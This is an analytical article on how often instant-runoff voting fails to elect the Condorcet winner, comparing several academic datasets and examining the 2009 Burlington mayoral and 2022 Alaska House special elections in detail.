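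The Wellesley data come from a study by the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, which believes it is the largest of its kind. The data cover 567 American contests, 327 Australian ones and 1,128 Scottish ones. The Scottish contests make up 56% of the total and were not held under IRV, so separate figures for each country are more informative than a single percentage for all three.

### Which elections go into the percentage

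Contests in which a candidate has a majority of first choices cannot produce a failure, so including them can greatly lower the failure rate. Suppose researchers find four failures among 200 contests without a first-choice majority, a rate of 2%. If they add 200 contests from the same places that did have a first-choice majority, the rate falls to 1%.

Graham-Squire and McCune leave out contests decided in the first round. They put the number of these contests at 100 or more. FairVote's *With ranked choice voting, 17% more votes make a difference* includes them in its dataset of more than 400 single-winner contests with at least three candidates, but it studies a different question, how many additional votes count for the finalists. Calia and colleagues also include some one-sided races, such as Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which Joe Biden won after Bernie Sanders, his last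 remaining rival, had withdrawn.

The broader total is the right one for estimating how often a city that adopts IRV will see a failure. The narrower total is better for judging how IRV performs when votes have to be transferred. It is also better for comparing voting rules. Plurality, IRV and any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner all choose a candidate with a first-choice majority, so including many such contests makes the rules look more alike.

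Leaving out contests with a first-choice majority matters much less for the Scottish data. Only 13 of the 1,128 contests have one, partly because parties divide their support among several candidates. Excluding those 13 would raise any failure rate by about 1% of its value, whereas the same step doubled the rate in the example above. Rates for all American contests and for all Scottish ones therefore describe very different mixes of elections.

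Graham-Squire and McCune calculate the rate of Condorcet failures from 181 elections instead of 182, because one election in their collection had no Condorcet winner and so could not fail to elect one. They include that election when they calculate the spoiler rate, since removing a losing candidate can still change who wins.

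## How often the Condorcet winner is elected

When an election has a Condorcet winner, IRV nearly always elects that candidate. In American contests where no candidate had a majority of first choices, Graham-Squire and McCune found that the Condorcet winner won 179 times and lost twice, a failure rate of 1.1%. The results of Calia and colleagues imply a higher rate, 1.6%, even though their sample includes contests with a first-choice majority, which cannot produce a failure. Both rates are based on only a few elections that the Condorcet winner lost, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

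### The largest collections

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy ran the largest study in 2024 and 2025. Its researchers analyzed about 4,000 real elections, about 2,000 of them political, and more than 60 million simulated ones, according to The Fulcrum's *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting*. They compared IRV with several Condorcet methods, which always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. They concluded that IRV and the Condorcet methods "agree an overwhelming amount of the time" in real elections, so choosing between them would make little practical difference.

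The Institute's summary gives no percentage for this agreement. Such a percentage would also differ slightly from a failure rate. When there is a cycle, no Condorcet winner exists, but a Condorcet method still has to pick someone. If IRV elects a different candidate, that counts as a disagreement but not as a failure to elect the Condorcet winner.

Todd and Volić give firmer numbers for the United States. They tested their own voting rule on 538 American elections from 1998 to 2024, including 28 for offices in the American Psychological Association. A Condorcet winner existed in 536 of them. They examine two in which the Condorcet winner lost under IRV, Burlington's 2009 mayoral election and Alaska's special House election of August 2022. If there were no others, IRV's failure rate would be 0.4%. But two is best treated as a minimum, because the study wasn't a test of IRV and may not have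 listed every failure.

The best evidence from other countries comes from Australia, where voters fill single parliamentary seats by IRV. In *Finding Condorcet* (Washington and Lee Law Review, 2024), the legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos analyzed almost 200 foreign IRV races. He concludes, in an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, that IRV "almost always elects the Condorcet winner". Todd and Volić later used a set of 328 Australian elections from Stephanopoulos, covering state legislative seats in New South Wales and Victoria and the 2021 mayoral elections in New South Wales. All 328 had a Condorcet winner.

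McCune and Wilson report that the Condorcet winner lost under IRV in the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill, a small municipality in Sydney. One failure in 328 elections would be a rate of 0.3%, but there may have been more. They were searching for IRV winners who were the weakest of the last three candidates on measures such as first and second choices combined. Their search did not find the Burlington or Alaska failures, so it could have missed similar ones in Australia.

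The search found one more American case, a 2021 city council election in Moab, Utah. Moab's voters were filling more than one seat, but McCune and Wilson recounted the ballots as if there were only one. The Condorcet winner lost that recount but may still have won a seat in the actual election.

Todd and Volić report a Condorcet winner in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. They don't report how often IRV would have elected that candidate.

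### American contests without a first-choice majority

Graham-Squire and McCune's count is smaller but easier to interpret. They left out contests that could not fail, tested all the others and named every failure they found. Their contests with a Condorcet winner came from these places:

| Place | Contests with a Condorcet winner | Condorcet failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York City | 41 | 0 |
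| San Francisco | 32 | 0 |
| Minneapolis | 25 | 0 |
| Oakland | 21 | 0 |
| Alaska | 13 | 1 |
| Maine | 11 | 0 |
| Burlington | 2 | 1 |
| 17 other places | 36 | 0 |
| Total | 181 | 2 |

Both failures to elect the Condorcet winner occurred in Alaska and Burlington, which held only 15 of these contests. In both elections, candidates from rival parties were competing for the office itself, whereas most of New York's contests were party primaries. Contests between rival parties may be more likely to split voters into three camps, but two failures are too few to establish that.

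Graham-Squire and McCune built on an earlier count by McCune and McCune, *Does the Choice of Preferential Voting Method Matter?* (2024), which covers 147 of the same 182 contests. Of those 147, 146 had a Condorcet winner, who lost only in Burlington, a failure rate of 0.7%. Graham-Squire and McCune added 35 contests. The Condorcet winner also lost in one of these, Alaska's special election, which raised the rate to 1.1%.

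Supporters of ranked-choice voting had reported similar results from older samples. FairVote's *All RCV Elections in the Bay Area So Far Have Produced Condorcet Winners* covers 138 elections in four California cities, including 46 without a first-choice majority, and reports no failures. Sightline, a think tank that favours the method, counted one failure, Burlington, in 140 American elections, or one in 84 after leaving out two-candidate races (Sightline, 2017). These samples overlap with each other and with the later academic ones, so their similar results are not independent confirmation.

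A newer collection shows that the rate depends on which contests are included. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) analyzed 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023, taken from FairVote's public ballot archive. Of these, 419 had a Condorcet winner, including 228 in which a candidate had a first-choice majority. The collection includes Burlington and Alaska, where the Condorcet winner lost. Those two elections are 0.5% of the 419 contests with a Condorcet winner, but 1.0% of the 191 that had a Condorcet winner and no first-choice majority.

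The main counts compare as follows:

| Source | Contests | With a Condorcet winner | Condorcet failures | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Todd and Volić | 538 American | 536 | at least 2 | at least 0.4% |
| Calia and colleagues | 452, mostly American | 450 | 7 | 1.6% |
| Fox and Bruyns | 421 American | 419 | at least 2 | at least 0.5% |
| Todd and Volić, with the Hunters Hill failure | 328 Australian | 328 | at least 1 | at least 0.3% |
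| Graham-Squire and McCune | 182 American, no first-choice majority | 181 | 2 | 1.1% |
| McCune and McCune | 147 American, no first-choice majority | 146 | 1 | 0.7% |

Some evidence also comes from outside public elections. Graham-Squire and McCune cite two studies that created tens of thousands of artificial elections by drawing ballots at random from American Psychological Association elections. IRV very rarely rejected a Condorcet winner in these artificial elections. In 69 elections held by trade unions and similar organizations, Calia and colleagues found 66 Condorcet winners, and IRV elected all but one of them.

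### The seven failures in the Temple data

Calia and colleagues, whose study is hosted by Temple University, report that 99.6% of their 452 political contests had a Condorcet winner, and that IRV elected that candidate in 98.4% of those contests. They don't give the number of contests in which IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner, but the percentages imply seven failures out of 450, since six would give 98.7% and eight would give 98.2%.

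Seven failures are hard to reconcile with the two that Graham-Squire and McCune found. Fox and Bruyns's collection comes from the main archive that Calia and colleagues used. If first-choice majorities were as common in the 452 contests as in that collection, about 205 contests lacked one and could have produced a failure. Seven failures would then be a rate of 3.4%, three times Graham-Squire and McCune's.

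Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the two samples, because they have many elections in common. If Calia and colleagues' sample included all 182 of Graham-Squire and McCune's contests, it would add only about 25 new contests without a majority, and five of those would have to be failures. With less overlap, there would be more new contests, but the failure rate among them would still be surprisingly high.

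One possible explanation is that the samples cover different kinds of elections. Calia and colleagues list Britain's Labour Party, Dublin, Meath in Ireland, Glasgow and "various Vermont precincts" among their sources. They classify Dublin and Glasgow as multi-seat elections but not Meath, so their single-seat group may include at least one Irish contest. If the Vermont precincts are parts of the same election, they could also have counted one failure more than once.

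Duplicate files could have the same effect. FairVote's archive supplied 430 sets of single-seat ballots, which leaves about 22 contests from elsewhere. Calia and colleagues also used PrefLib, and both archives contain Burlington's 2009 election. Counting that election twice would explain one extra failure but not five.

Different handling of incomplete ballots seems less likely to be the cause. Calia and colleagues count a ballot that ranks only one of two candidates as a vote for that candidate, as Graham-Squire and McCune do. In Burlington, the two teams' ballots give the same totals for the Condorcet winner against each of the two main rivals.

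Calia and colleagues deleted losing candidates one at a time from 444 elections and found only five spoilers under IRV, which suggests that the seven contests do not all resemble Burlington. When IRV rejects a Condorcet winner in a three-way race, deleting the losing finalist normally changes the result, so the test should find a spoiler. A three-way cycle also produces one. Some of the seven contests may be missing from the 444, or may have had so many candidates that no single deletion changed the winner. The data may also contain errors.

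Calia and colleagues do not name the seven contests, so the cause is unknown. Graham-Squire and McCune's rate is more reliable for now because they identify both failures and publish their ballot totals.

### Plurality and other rules on the same ballots

Calia and colleagues also applied other voting rules to their ballots. For plurality, they counted each voter's first choice as that voter's only vote. The Borda count gives a candidate more points for each higher ranking and elects the candidate with the most points. Baldwin's method eliminates the candidate with the fewest Borda points in each round. Their percentages imply these results for the 450 contests with a Condorcet winner:

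| Voting rule | Condorcet winner elected | Condorcet winner rejected | Share rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRV | 443 | 7 | 1.6% |
| Borda count | 430 | 20 | 4.4% |
| Baldwin's method | 424 | 26 | 5.8% |
| Plurality | 417 | 33 | 7.3% |

IRV elected 26 more Condorcet winners than plurality did. The difference is clearer among contests without a first-choice majority. If there were about 205 of these, plurality failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 16% of them. FairVote's Bay Area figures are similar. The candidate with the most first choices lost to a Condorcet winner in seven of the 46 contests without a majority (15%).

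These percentages come from a plurality count of ballots that voters filled in for IRV. Calia and colleagues note that voters might choose someone other than their first choice if they had only one vote. Many would abandon a favourite with little chance of winning, and some candidates would not run. These changes could help or hurt Condorcet winners. A compromise candidate might gain votes from minor candidates' supporters, but might lose votes if polls showed them in third place.

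In the two known American elections where ranked-choice voting failed to elect the Condorcet winner, plurality would have failed too. On the same ballots, it would have elected the Republican Kurt Wright in Burlington and the Democrat Mary Peltola in Alaska.

Baldwin's method did worse than its theoretical properties suggest. It always elects the Condorcet winner if every voter ranks every candidate, but it loses that guarantee when voters leave candidates unranked, as they often do in real elections. Calia and colleagues give the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election as an example. IRV and plurality both elected the Condorcet winner, James Bray, but Baldwin's method and the Borda count would have chosen someone else.

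Fox and Bruyns tested five versions of the Borda count, which differ in how they score ranks and unranked candidates. Depending on the version, the Condorcet winner lost in 2.6% to 5.5% of the 419 contests that had one. The rate was lowest under a version that doubles the points for each higher rank, which gives first choices extra weight.

Fox and Bruyns compare those rates with the 1.1% that Graham-Squire and McCune found for IRV, but warn that the samples differ. The comparison understates IRV's advantage because Graham-Squire and McCune's rate excludes contests with a first-choice majority, which Fox and Bruyns include. In Fox and Bruyns's sample, the two known IRV failures amount to 0.5%.

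### How uncertain the rate is

Two failures in 181 contests give only a rough estimate of the underlying failure rate. Assuming every contest had the same chance of failure, independent of the others, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is about 0.1% to 3.9%. If the chance were 3.9%, the probability of seeing two or fewer failures would be only 2.5%, as would the probability of seeing two or more if the chance were 0.13%.

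At the low end of that range, a Condorcet winner would lose in about one in 750 contests without a first-choice majority, compared with about one in 25 at the high end. In a city that fills a dozen offices by IRV, this might never happen at the lower rate, but it could be expected every few election cycles at the higher rate if most contests needed transfers.

The same calculation for Calia and colleagues' seven failures in 450 contests gives a range of 0.6% to 3.2%. The two ranges overlap, but they measure different things because only Calia and colleagues include contests with a first-choice majority. Combining the two samples would not give a valid narrower range, since it would count many elections twice.

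Even the range 0.1% to 3.9% is probably too narrow. The calculation treats the contests as independent, but many shared voters, local politics and an election date. All 41 New York contests took place in 2021, and all 13 Alaskan contests took place in 2022. The sample also isn't random, because it contains only places that adopted IRV and released their ballots. A state with three evenly matched parties could have a much higher rate than a city where most contests are between members of the same party.

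More elections would narrow the range, but slowly. With 11 failures in 1,000 independent contests without a majority, the rate would still be 1.1%, with a range of about 0.6% to 2.0%. Fox and Bruyns's collection spans 20 years and has only 193 such contests.

### Contests with three strong candidates

An average over all contests may be a poor guide to a close three-way race. Many contests go to a second round only because minor candidates keep the leader just below 50%. A Condorcet failure is much more likely when the third-placed candidate could plausibly beat either of the top two.

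Some elections with three names on the ballot do not have three strong candidates. McCune and Wilson's collection has 133 American elections with exactly three official candidates, but the third candidate is often weak. In Alaska's 2022 election for House District 6, for instance, one of the three candidates received only 351 of 9,519 first choices, according to Fox and Bruyns.

In another test, Graham-Squire and McCune looked for losing candidates who could have won if some of the voters who preferred them to the winner had ranked them first. They found such a candidate in seven of the 182 elections. One of the seven had no Condorcet winner. IRV elected the Condorcet winner in four of the other six, but not in Burlington or Alaska.

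San Francisco's 2020 District 7 contest also meets this definition, although Graham-Squire and McCune do not list it. IRV would have eliminated Melgar, the Condorcet winner, if 798 of the voters who ranked Melgar third had ranked Nguyen first instead of Engardio. If 850 had done so, Nguyen would also have beaten Engardio in the last round, 17,413 to 17,319.

Including District 7, IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two of seven contests, or 29% (95% confidence interval: about 4% to 71%). The true rate in three-way races is probably below 29%, because this test selects contests that were already close to a different result and leaves out those the Condorcet winner won comfortably. It may also have missed other cases like District 7.

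In the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, IRV elected the Condorcet winner, Pat McCarthy. With three candidates left, Shawn Bunney had 41% of the vote, McCarthy had 32% and Goings had 27%. Goings was eliminated, about 14,800 votes behind McCarthy, who then beat Bunney by 136,346 to 132,292. If 15,000 of the voters who ranked Bunney, Goings and McCarthy in that order had put Goings first, IRV would have eliminated McCarthy, who would still have beaten both rivals head to head.

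In FairVote's Bay Area figures, 46 contests had no first-choice majority. In 17 of them, the eventual winner trailed in first choices or led by less than five percentage points. None of the 17 was a Condorcet failure, but they were not necessarily at much risk of one, because the race for first place can be close without a strong third candidate.

The available data therefore support a low overall failure rate, but they are not enough to give a reliable rate for three-way races. To calculate that, researchers would need to list every contest in which the third candidate had, say, at least a quarter of the vote when three remained, and count how many of those the Condorcet winner lost.

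### The most recent elections

The American rates above include no elections after 2024, the last year in Todd and Volić's American collection, so they leave out New York City's 2025 primaries and the 2026 elections in Alaska, Maine and Washington, DC.

Some recent contests can be checked without individual ballots. The winners of Alaska's elections for governor and U.S. Senate in November 2026 each had a majority of first choices, so they were also the Condorcet winners.

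In Alaska's U.S. House race, the Republican Nick Begich beat the independent Bill Hill in the last round, so IRV could have failed to elect a Condorcet winner only if one of the eliminated candidates would have beaten them both. The stronger eliminated candidate was the Democrat Eric Hafner.

Begich was almost certainly the Condorcet winner. Hafner would have needed at least 114,950 of Hill's voters, or 94%, to beat Begich head to head. To beat Hill as well, Hafner would have needed at least 98,507 of Begich's voters, or 71%, to rank Hafner, a Democrat, above Hill, an independent. The Libertarian Jim McDermott would have needed about 90% of Hill's and Hafner's voters combined just to beat Begich.

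## Burlington 2009 and Alaska 2022: two Condorcet winners who lost

A Condorcet winner lost under IRV in Burlington's mayoral election of March 2009 and in Alaska's special election for the U.S. House in August 2022. Andy Montroll, a Democrat, would have beaten every rival head to head in Burlington, as would Nick Begich, a Republican, in Alaska. Each was eliminated in third place. The published ballots show how many voters preferred each of them to the winner and which voters the result hurt. People who have studied these ballots still disagree about whether either candidate should have won.

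### How Montroll lost in Burlington

Burlington, the largest city in Vermont, was holding its second mayoral election under IRV. The incumbent, Bob Kiss, belonged to the Vermont Progressive Party, which competes with the Democrats on the left. The Republican, Kurt Wright, had the most first choices (2,951), followed by Kiss (2,585), Montroll (2,063) and an independent, Dan Smith (1,306). After Smith and the minor candidates had dropped out, voters had ranked the other three as follows, according to Graham-Squire and McCune:

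| Number of ballots | Highest of the three | Next | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,043 | Kiss | Montroll | Wright |
| 371 | Kiss | Wright | Montroll |
| 568 | Kiss | none | none |
| 1,332 | Montroll | Kiss | Wright |
| 767 | Montroll | Wright | Kiss |
| 455 | Montroll | none | none |
| 495 | Wright | Kiss | Montroll |
| 1,513 | Wright | Montroll | Kiss |
| 1,289 | Wright | none | none |

Wright now had 3,297 votes, Kiss had 2,982 and Montroll had 2,554. IRV eliminated Montroll, who was 428 votes behind Kiss. Of Montroll's ballots, 1,332 went to Kiss and 767 to Wright, and Kiss won the last round by 4,314 to 4,064. The official result was 4,313 to 4,061.

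Against Kiss alone, Montroll would have kept those 2,554 ballots and gained the 1,513 that ranked Wright first and Montroll second, winning by 4,067 to 3,477. Against Wright, he would have won by 4,597 to 3,668. Anthony Gierzynski, a political scientist at the University of Vermont, published the same totals in *Instant Runoff Voting*, a critical assessment of the method. Montroll would also have beaten Smith and the remaining candidate, James Simpson, by wider margins, so he was the Condorcet winner.

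Wright was the spoiler. If Wright is deleted from the ballots, Montroll meets Kiss in the last round and wins. Unlike the minor candidates people usually call spoilers, Wright led on first choices and finished only 250 votes behind Kiss. IRV's supporters could fairly answer that the count prevented a different kind of spoiling, in which Kiss and Montroll split the vote and Wright wins, even though Wright would have lost to either of them head to head.

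### Repeal and return

FairVote's *Burlington Holds Second Highly Successful Instant Runoff Voting Election* praised the 2009 count as smooth and easy for voters. On March 2, 2010, Burlington's voters repealed instant runoff voting by 3,972 votes to 3,669, according to Ballotpedia's *Burlington, Vermont, Question 5, Repeal of Ranked-Choice Voting Measure (March 2010)*.

Montroll's defeat was not the only possible reason for the repeal. In *Burlington Residents Seek Repeal of Instant Runoff Voting*, the local columnist Shay Totten asked how much of the campaign was really about Kiss, whose administration was in trouble over the city-owned Burlington Telecom and other matters. FairVote's director pointed out that IRV had won in five of the seven wards (Richie, 2010, *Lessons from Burlington*). *Instant runoff rejected* (Briggs, 2010) attributes the result to heavy votes for repeal in two conservative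 wards in the New North End. Those wards had been Wright's strongholds, and his supporters had good reason to dislike the 2009 result, but they might have disliked it just as much if Montroll had never run.

The repeal would not have helped Montroll either. It restored the city's earlier rule, which sends the top two candidates to a runoff if nobody gets more than 40% of the vote. Based on the first choices in 2009, Wright and Kiss would have gone to a runoff, which Kiss would have won if voters had kept the same preferences.

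Burlington's voters brought back ranked ballots for city council elections in March 2021, by 64% to 36% (Ballotpedia, *Burlington, Vermont, voters approve a measure March 2 to use ranked-choice voting*). Two years later, 64.4% voted to extend them to mayoral and other city elections (*Ranked Choice Voting is a Popular Success in Burlington's Town Meeting Day Election*, by the advocacy group VPIRG). The change became law in May 2023 without the governor's signature (Vermont General Assembly, *H.508 (Act M-9)*, 2023). In the next mayoral election, in 2024, Emma Mulvaney-Stanak won 51.4% of first choices, according to News From The States, so she was also the Condorcet winner.

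In *The Performance of Instant Runoff Voting in Burlington Vermont*, testimony to the state legislature, Robert Bristow-Johnson (2023) objected to the 2009 result but argued for keeping ranked ballots and counting them by a Condorcet method.

### How Begich lost in Alaska

Alaska held its special election because Don Young, a Republican who had represented the state in the House since 1973, died in March 2022. Forty-eight candidates entered the June primary, from which the top four advanced. One of the four, the independent Al Gross, withdrew, leaving two Republicans, Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin, and one Democrat, Mary Peltola. Leaving aside write-in candidates, Graham-Squire and McCune sort the ballots as follows:

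| Number of ballots | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27,070 | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
| 15,478 | Begich | Peltola | Palin |
| 11,262 | Begich | none | none |
| 34,078 | Palin | Begich | Peltola |
| 3,659 | Palin | Peltola | Begich |
| 21,237 | Palin | none | none |
| 47,407 | Peltola | Begich | Palin |
| 4,647 | Peltola | Palin | Begich |
| 23,733 | Peltola | none | none |

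Peltola had about 40% of first choices, Palin 31% and Begich 29%. Begich was 5,164 votes behind Palin and was eliminated first. In the official final round, Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026.

Begich would have beaten Peltola head to head by 87,888 to 79,446. Begich's total combines 53,810 first choices with the 34,078 ballots that ranked Palin first and Begich second, and Peltola's combines 75,787 first choices with 3,659 second choices from Palin's voters. Begich would have beaten Palin by much more, 101,217 to 63,621, because 47,407 of Peltola's voters ranked Begich second and only 4,647 ranked Palin second.

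The text of the same study puts Begich ahead of Peltola by 93,052 to 79,558, which does not match its ballot table. The first number looks like an addition error, because adding the 34,078 ballots to Palin's 58,974 first choices, instead of to Begich's 53,810, gives exactly 93,052. The second is probably a misprint for 79,458, which is Peltola's total using the official count of 75,799 first choices instead of the table's 75,787.

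Other counts support the totals in the table. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, processed the ballots to match the state's published totals and found that Begich beat Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Clelland (2023) independently obtained the same numbers in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*.

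The official round totals can confirm only part of this. Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives special election in Alaska, 2022* lists 27,053 transfers from Begich to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola, the same numbers as in the 2022 ballot table. But the official count never used the second choices of Palin's and Peltola's voters, so only the cast vote record shows them.

That record has small gaps and ambiguities. It omits ballots that officials counted only by hand, according to the Alaska Division of Elections' *2022 Special General Election for U.S. Representative* (2022). Under the state's rules, a ballot stops counting once the tally reaches a double-marked rank or two skipped ranks in a row, and researchers can process some of these ballots in slightly different ways. Another independent count, in litarvan's *When Things Get Worse*, gave Peltola 91,276 votes in the last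 round, ten more than the official total. Differences of this size are far smaller than Begich's lead of more than 8,400 over Peltola.

### Two similar squeezes with different parties

The two elections produced very similar vote shares:

| | Burlington | Alaska |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ballots in the three-way count | 8,833 | 188,571 |
| Condorcet winner's votes | Montroll, 28.9% | Begich, 28.5% |
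| IRV winner's votes | Kiss, 33.8% | Peltola, 40.2% |
| Losing finalist's votes | Wright, 37.3% | Palin, 31.3% |
| Condorcet winner against IRV winner | 53.9% to 46.1% | 52.5% to 47.5% |
| Condorcet winner against losing finalist | 55.6% to 44.4% | 61.4% to 38.6% |
| IRV winner against losing finalist | 51.5% to 48.5% | 51.5% to 48.5% |

The head-to-head percentages leave out ballots that ranked neither candidate.

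In both elections, the Condorcet winner stood politically between the other two. If Alaska's candidates fall on a line from Peltola through Begich to Palin, few voters who ranked Peltola or Palin first should have ranked the other second. Only 4.4% of all ballots had such a ranking. In Burlington, on a line from Kiss through Montroll to Wright, the share was 9.8%. The centre squeeze therefore describes both contests well, and Alaska's slightly better.

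Burlington had three parties, two of them on the left. The Condorcet winner, Montroll, and the IRV winner, Kiss, came from those two, so Montroll's voters ranked Kiss second more often than Wright (52% to 30%). In Alaska, the Condorcet winner, Begich, belonged to the same party as the losing finalist, Palin, so his voters ranked her second more often than Peltola, who won (50% to 29%).

More of Begich's voters might have supported Palin after a friendlier campaign. *From Peltola to Begich, Ranked Choice Voting Delivered What Alaskans Wanted* (Vanderklipp 2026), published by the pro-reform think tank Sightline, describes the two Republicans trading insults while Peltola stayed on good terms with both. It also notes that 27% of Begich's supporters voted for non-Republicans in the primary for governor, so many of them were not reliable Republican voters.

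Both winners would also have lost if some of their opponents' voters had ranked them first, a result that voting theorists call a monotonicity failure. In Alaska, if 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have fallen behind Begich and been eliminated. Begich would then have beaten Peltola by about 2,400 votes. In Burlington, Kiss would have lost if he had been the first choice of 750 more voters, made up of 450 who ranked only Wright and 300 who ranked Wright first and Kiss second. Wright would have finished seven votes behind Montroll, who would then have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927.

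### Who lost out

The voters with the clearest complaint were those who ranked the losing finalist first, the Condorcet winner second and the IRV winner last. They got their last choice, but would have got their second if their favourite had not run. There were 1,513 of these voters in Burlington (17% of the ballots) and 34,078 in Alaska (18%).

Most of these voters were probably conservatives. In Burlington, they could have had a Democratic mayor instead of a Progressive one, and in Alaska, a Republican representative instead of a Democratic one.

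Some Republicans complained about the Alaska result, though not on Begich's behalf. Vanderklipp quotes Palin saying that ranked-choice voting had effectively disenfranchised 60% of the state's voters, and reports a similar protest from Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas. They were right that the two Republican candidates together had 60% of first choices and that one of them would have beaten Peltola head-to-head, but that candidate was Begich. Palin would have lost to either opponent, and her presence kept Begich out of the last round. Vanderklipp defends the result by showing that Alaskans preferred Peltola to Palin, but does not consider the ballots that put Begich ahead of Peltola.

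Bristow-Johnson argues that Wright's supporters in Burlington would have been better off "voting their fears" by ranking Montroll first. The ballots show that if only 372 of the 1,513 had done so, Wright would have been eliminated instead of Montroll, and Montroll would have won.

Gierzynski makes the stronger claim that the Wright voters who preferred Montroll to Kiss would have done better to stay at home. But Kiss would still have won. At least 744 of these voters would have had to stay home for Wright to fall behind Montroll. Each absence would also have taken a vote from Montroll against Kiss, and his head-to-head lead over Kiss was only 590.

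Some Palin voters in Alaska could have got a result they preferred by staying home. If 5,165 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had not voted, Palin would have been eliminated first. Begich would then have beaten Peltola, because his head-to-head lead of 8,442 votes was larger than the number of ballots lost. Voting theorists call this a no-show paradox, and in their 2022 article Graham-Squire and McCune describe it as the first documented in an American IRV election.

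### What plurality or party primaries might have done

Plurality voting would have elected Wright in Burlington and Peltola in Alaska on the ballots as cast. Any claim about who would have won if the elections had actually been held under another system is conjecture.

Under plurality, people in Burlington might well have voted differently. Most of Kiss's supporters ranked Montroll second, and just over half of Montroll's ranked Kiss second. They would have had a strong reason to unite behind one of the two, and either could have beaten Wright. Alaska's Republicans would have had the same incentive, but uniting would have worked only if they chose Begich. Palin had more first choices and was better known, so they might have chosen her instead, and she would have lost to Peltola.

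Ordinary party primaries would probably not have helped Montroll, because Burlington's three main candidates belonged to different parties. Gierzynski thinks groups with similar politics, such as Vermont's Progressives and Democrats, should agree on one candidate before an election, and argues that IRV lets them avoid doing so. But even a joint primary might have nominated Kiss. Among voters who ranked Kiss or Montroll highest of the final three candidates, Kiss led 2,982 to 2,554.

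A Republican primary might have eliminated Begich in Alaska too. Palin led him by 58,974 to 53,810 in first choices. She had also come first in the June primary, in which Peltola won only about a tenth of the vote, according to *Ranked-choice voting thwarts voters intentions*, an article from the conservative think tank American Experiment. Peltola would then have beaten Palin, as she did in the last round of IRV.

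Begich's chances would have depended on who could vote in the primary. Peltola's supporters ranked him second ten times as often as they ranked Palin second, so he might have won a Republican primary open to all voters if even a modest number of Peltola's supporters had voted in it. Based on the August ballots, he would then have won the seat.

### The case for electing the Condorcet winner

The law professor Edward Foley and the economist Eric Maskin believe Begich should have won. They criticised Alaska's system in a 2022 newspaper column and set out a fuller argument, based on three principles, in *Condorcet Voting* (2025).

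The simplest principle is majority will, which holds that if most voters prefer one candidate to another, the less preferred candidate should not win. Alaska broke this principle by electing Peltola, because more voters preferred Begich to Peltola than the reverse. Burlington also broke it by electing Kiss when more voters preferred Montroll to him than the reverse.

Foley and Maskin's second principle is that a compromise is better than a victory for either extreme. They rely on a theorem that Duncan Black published in 1948. Suppose the candidates stand on a line, and voters like a candidate less the farther that candidate is from their favourite in either direction. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other candidate head to head. In Alaska, Peltola's supporters, at one end of the line, were 40% of voters, and Palin's, at the other end, were 31%. Neither group included half the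 voters, so the middle voter was a Begich supporter.

The theorem explains why Begich was the Condorcet winner, but whether the middle voter's favourite ought to win depends on how much one values compromise. Foley (2023) argues that a related proposal would do more than IRV to counter political polarisation in the United States. Two elections cannot test that claim, since any effect on polarisation would also depend on how candidates and voters adapted to the new rule.

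The last principle, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that a choice between two serious candidates should not depend on how voters feel about a third who should not win anyway. Suppose Palin is moved to the bottom of every Alaskan ballot. Begich then leads Peltola by 87,888 to 79,446, and nearly any voting rule would elect him, though no voter has changed their mind about Begich and Peltola. If Begich should win on the altered ballots, Foley and Maskin's reasoning implies that Peltola should not win on the real ones. Palin should not win either, because she lost to both, so Begich should win.

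Graham-Squire and McCune make the same argument with a story. Alaskans are offered Begich or Peltola and choose Begich. When they are told they can also have Palin, they reject Palin and switch to Peltola. Graham-Squire and McCune find the story compelling but don't think it settles the matter. They write that if Begich had won, Peltola's supporters would have protested that she had the most first choices.

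Arrow proved that no ranked voting rule can meet the independence condition in every election. A Condorcet method meets it when there is a clear order of head-to-head winners, as in both of these elections, but needs a backup rule for cycles. In 2022, Foley and Maskin proposed using Baldwin's method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest Borda points, and called it Total Vote Runoff. It would have eliminated Palin first in Alaska and Wright first among Burlington's last three candidates, so Begich and Montroll would have won.

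A "majority" in these arguments can mean a majority of all ballots or only of those that express a preference between two candidates. Begich's 87,888 votes against Peltola were a majority of the ballots expressing a preference between them, but only 46.6% of all ballots, because 21,237 voters ranked Palin alone. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) confirms from the cast vote record that Begich was the Condorcet winner, but describes his wins over both Peltola and Palin as the preference of a majority of voters. Only his win over Palin, at 53.7%, had the support of a majority of all voters. Montroll's total against Kiss was similarly 46.0% of the ballots in the three-way count.

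The IRV winners had no outright majority either. Peltola's final total was 48.4% of all ballots in Alaska, and Kiss's was 48.8% of the ballots in Burlington's three-way count. The majority principle therefore needs the weaker form Bristow-Johnson gives it: if more voters prefer A to B than B to A, B should not be elected.

### The case for first-choice support

Steven Hill, who supports ranked-choice voting, rejects judging a voting rule by whether it elects the Condorcet winner. People who do so "use the wrong standard", according to a summary of Hill (2022), *Alaska Election Results Show Why Condorcet Is Obsolete*. On this view, a winner needs a solid base of voters who want that candidate most, as well as wider acceptance. Peltola had almost 22,000 more first choices than Begich.

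This argument works better for Alaska than for Burlington. When three candidates remained in Burlington, Kiss led Montroll by only 428 votes, and Wright led them both. If first choices alone decided the election, Wright would have become mayor. Anyone defending Kiss's win therefore has to explain why first choices should count when eliminating Montroll, but lower choices should count when deciding between Kiss and Wright.

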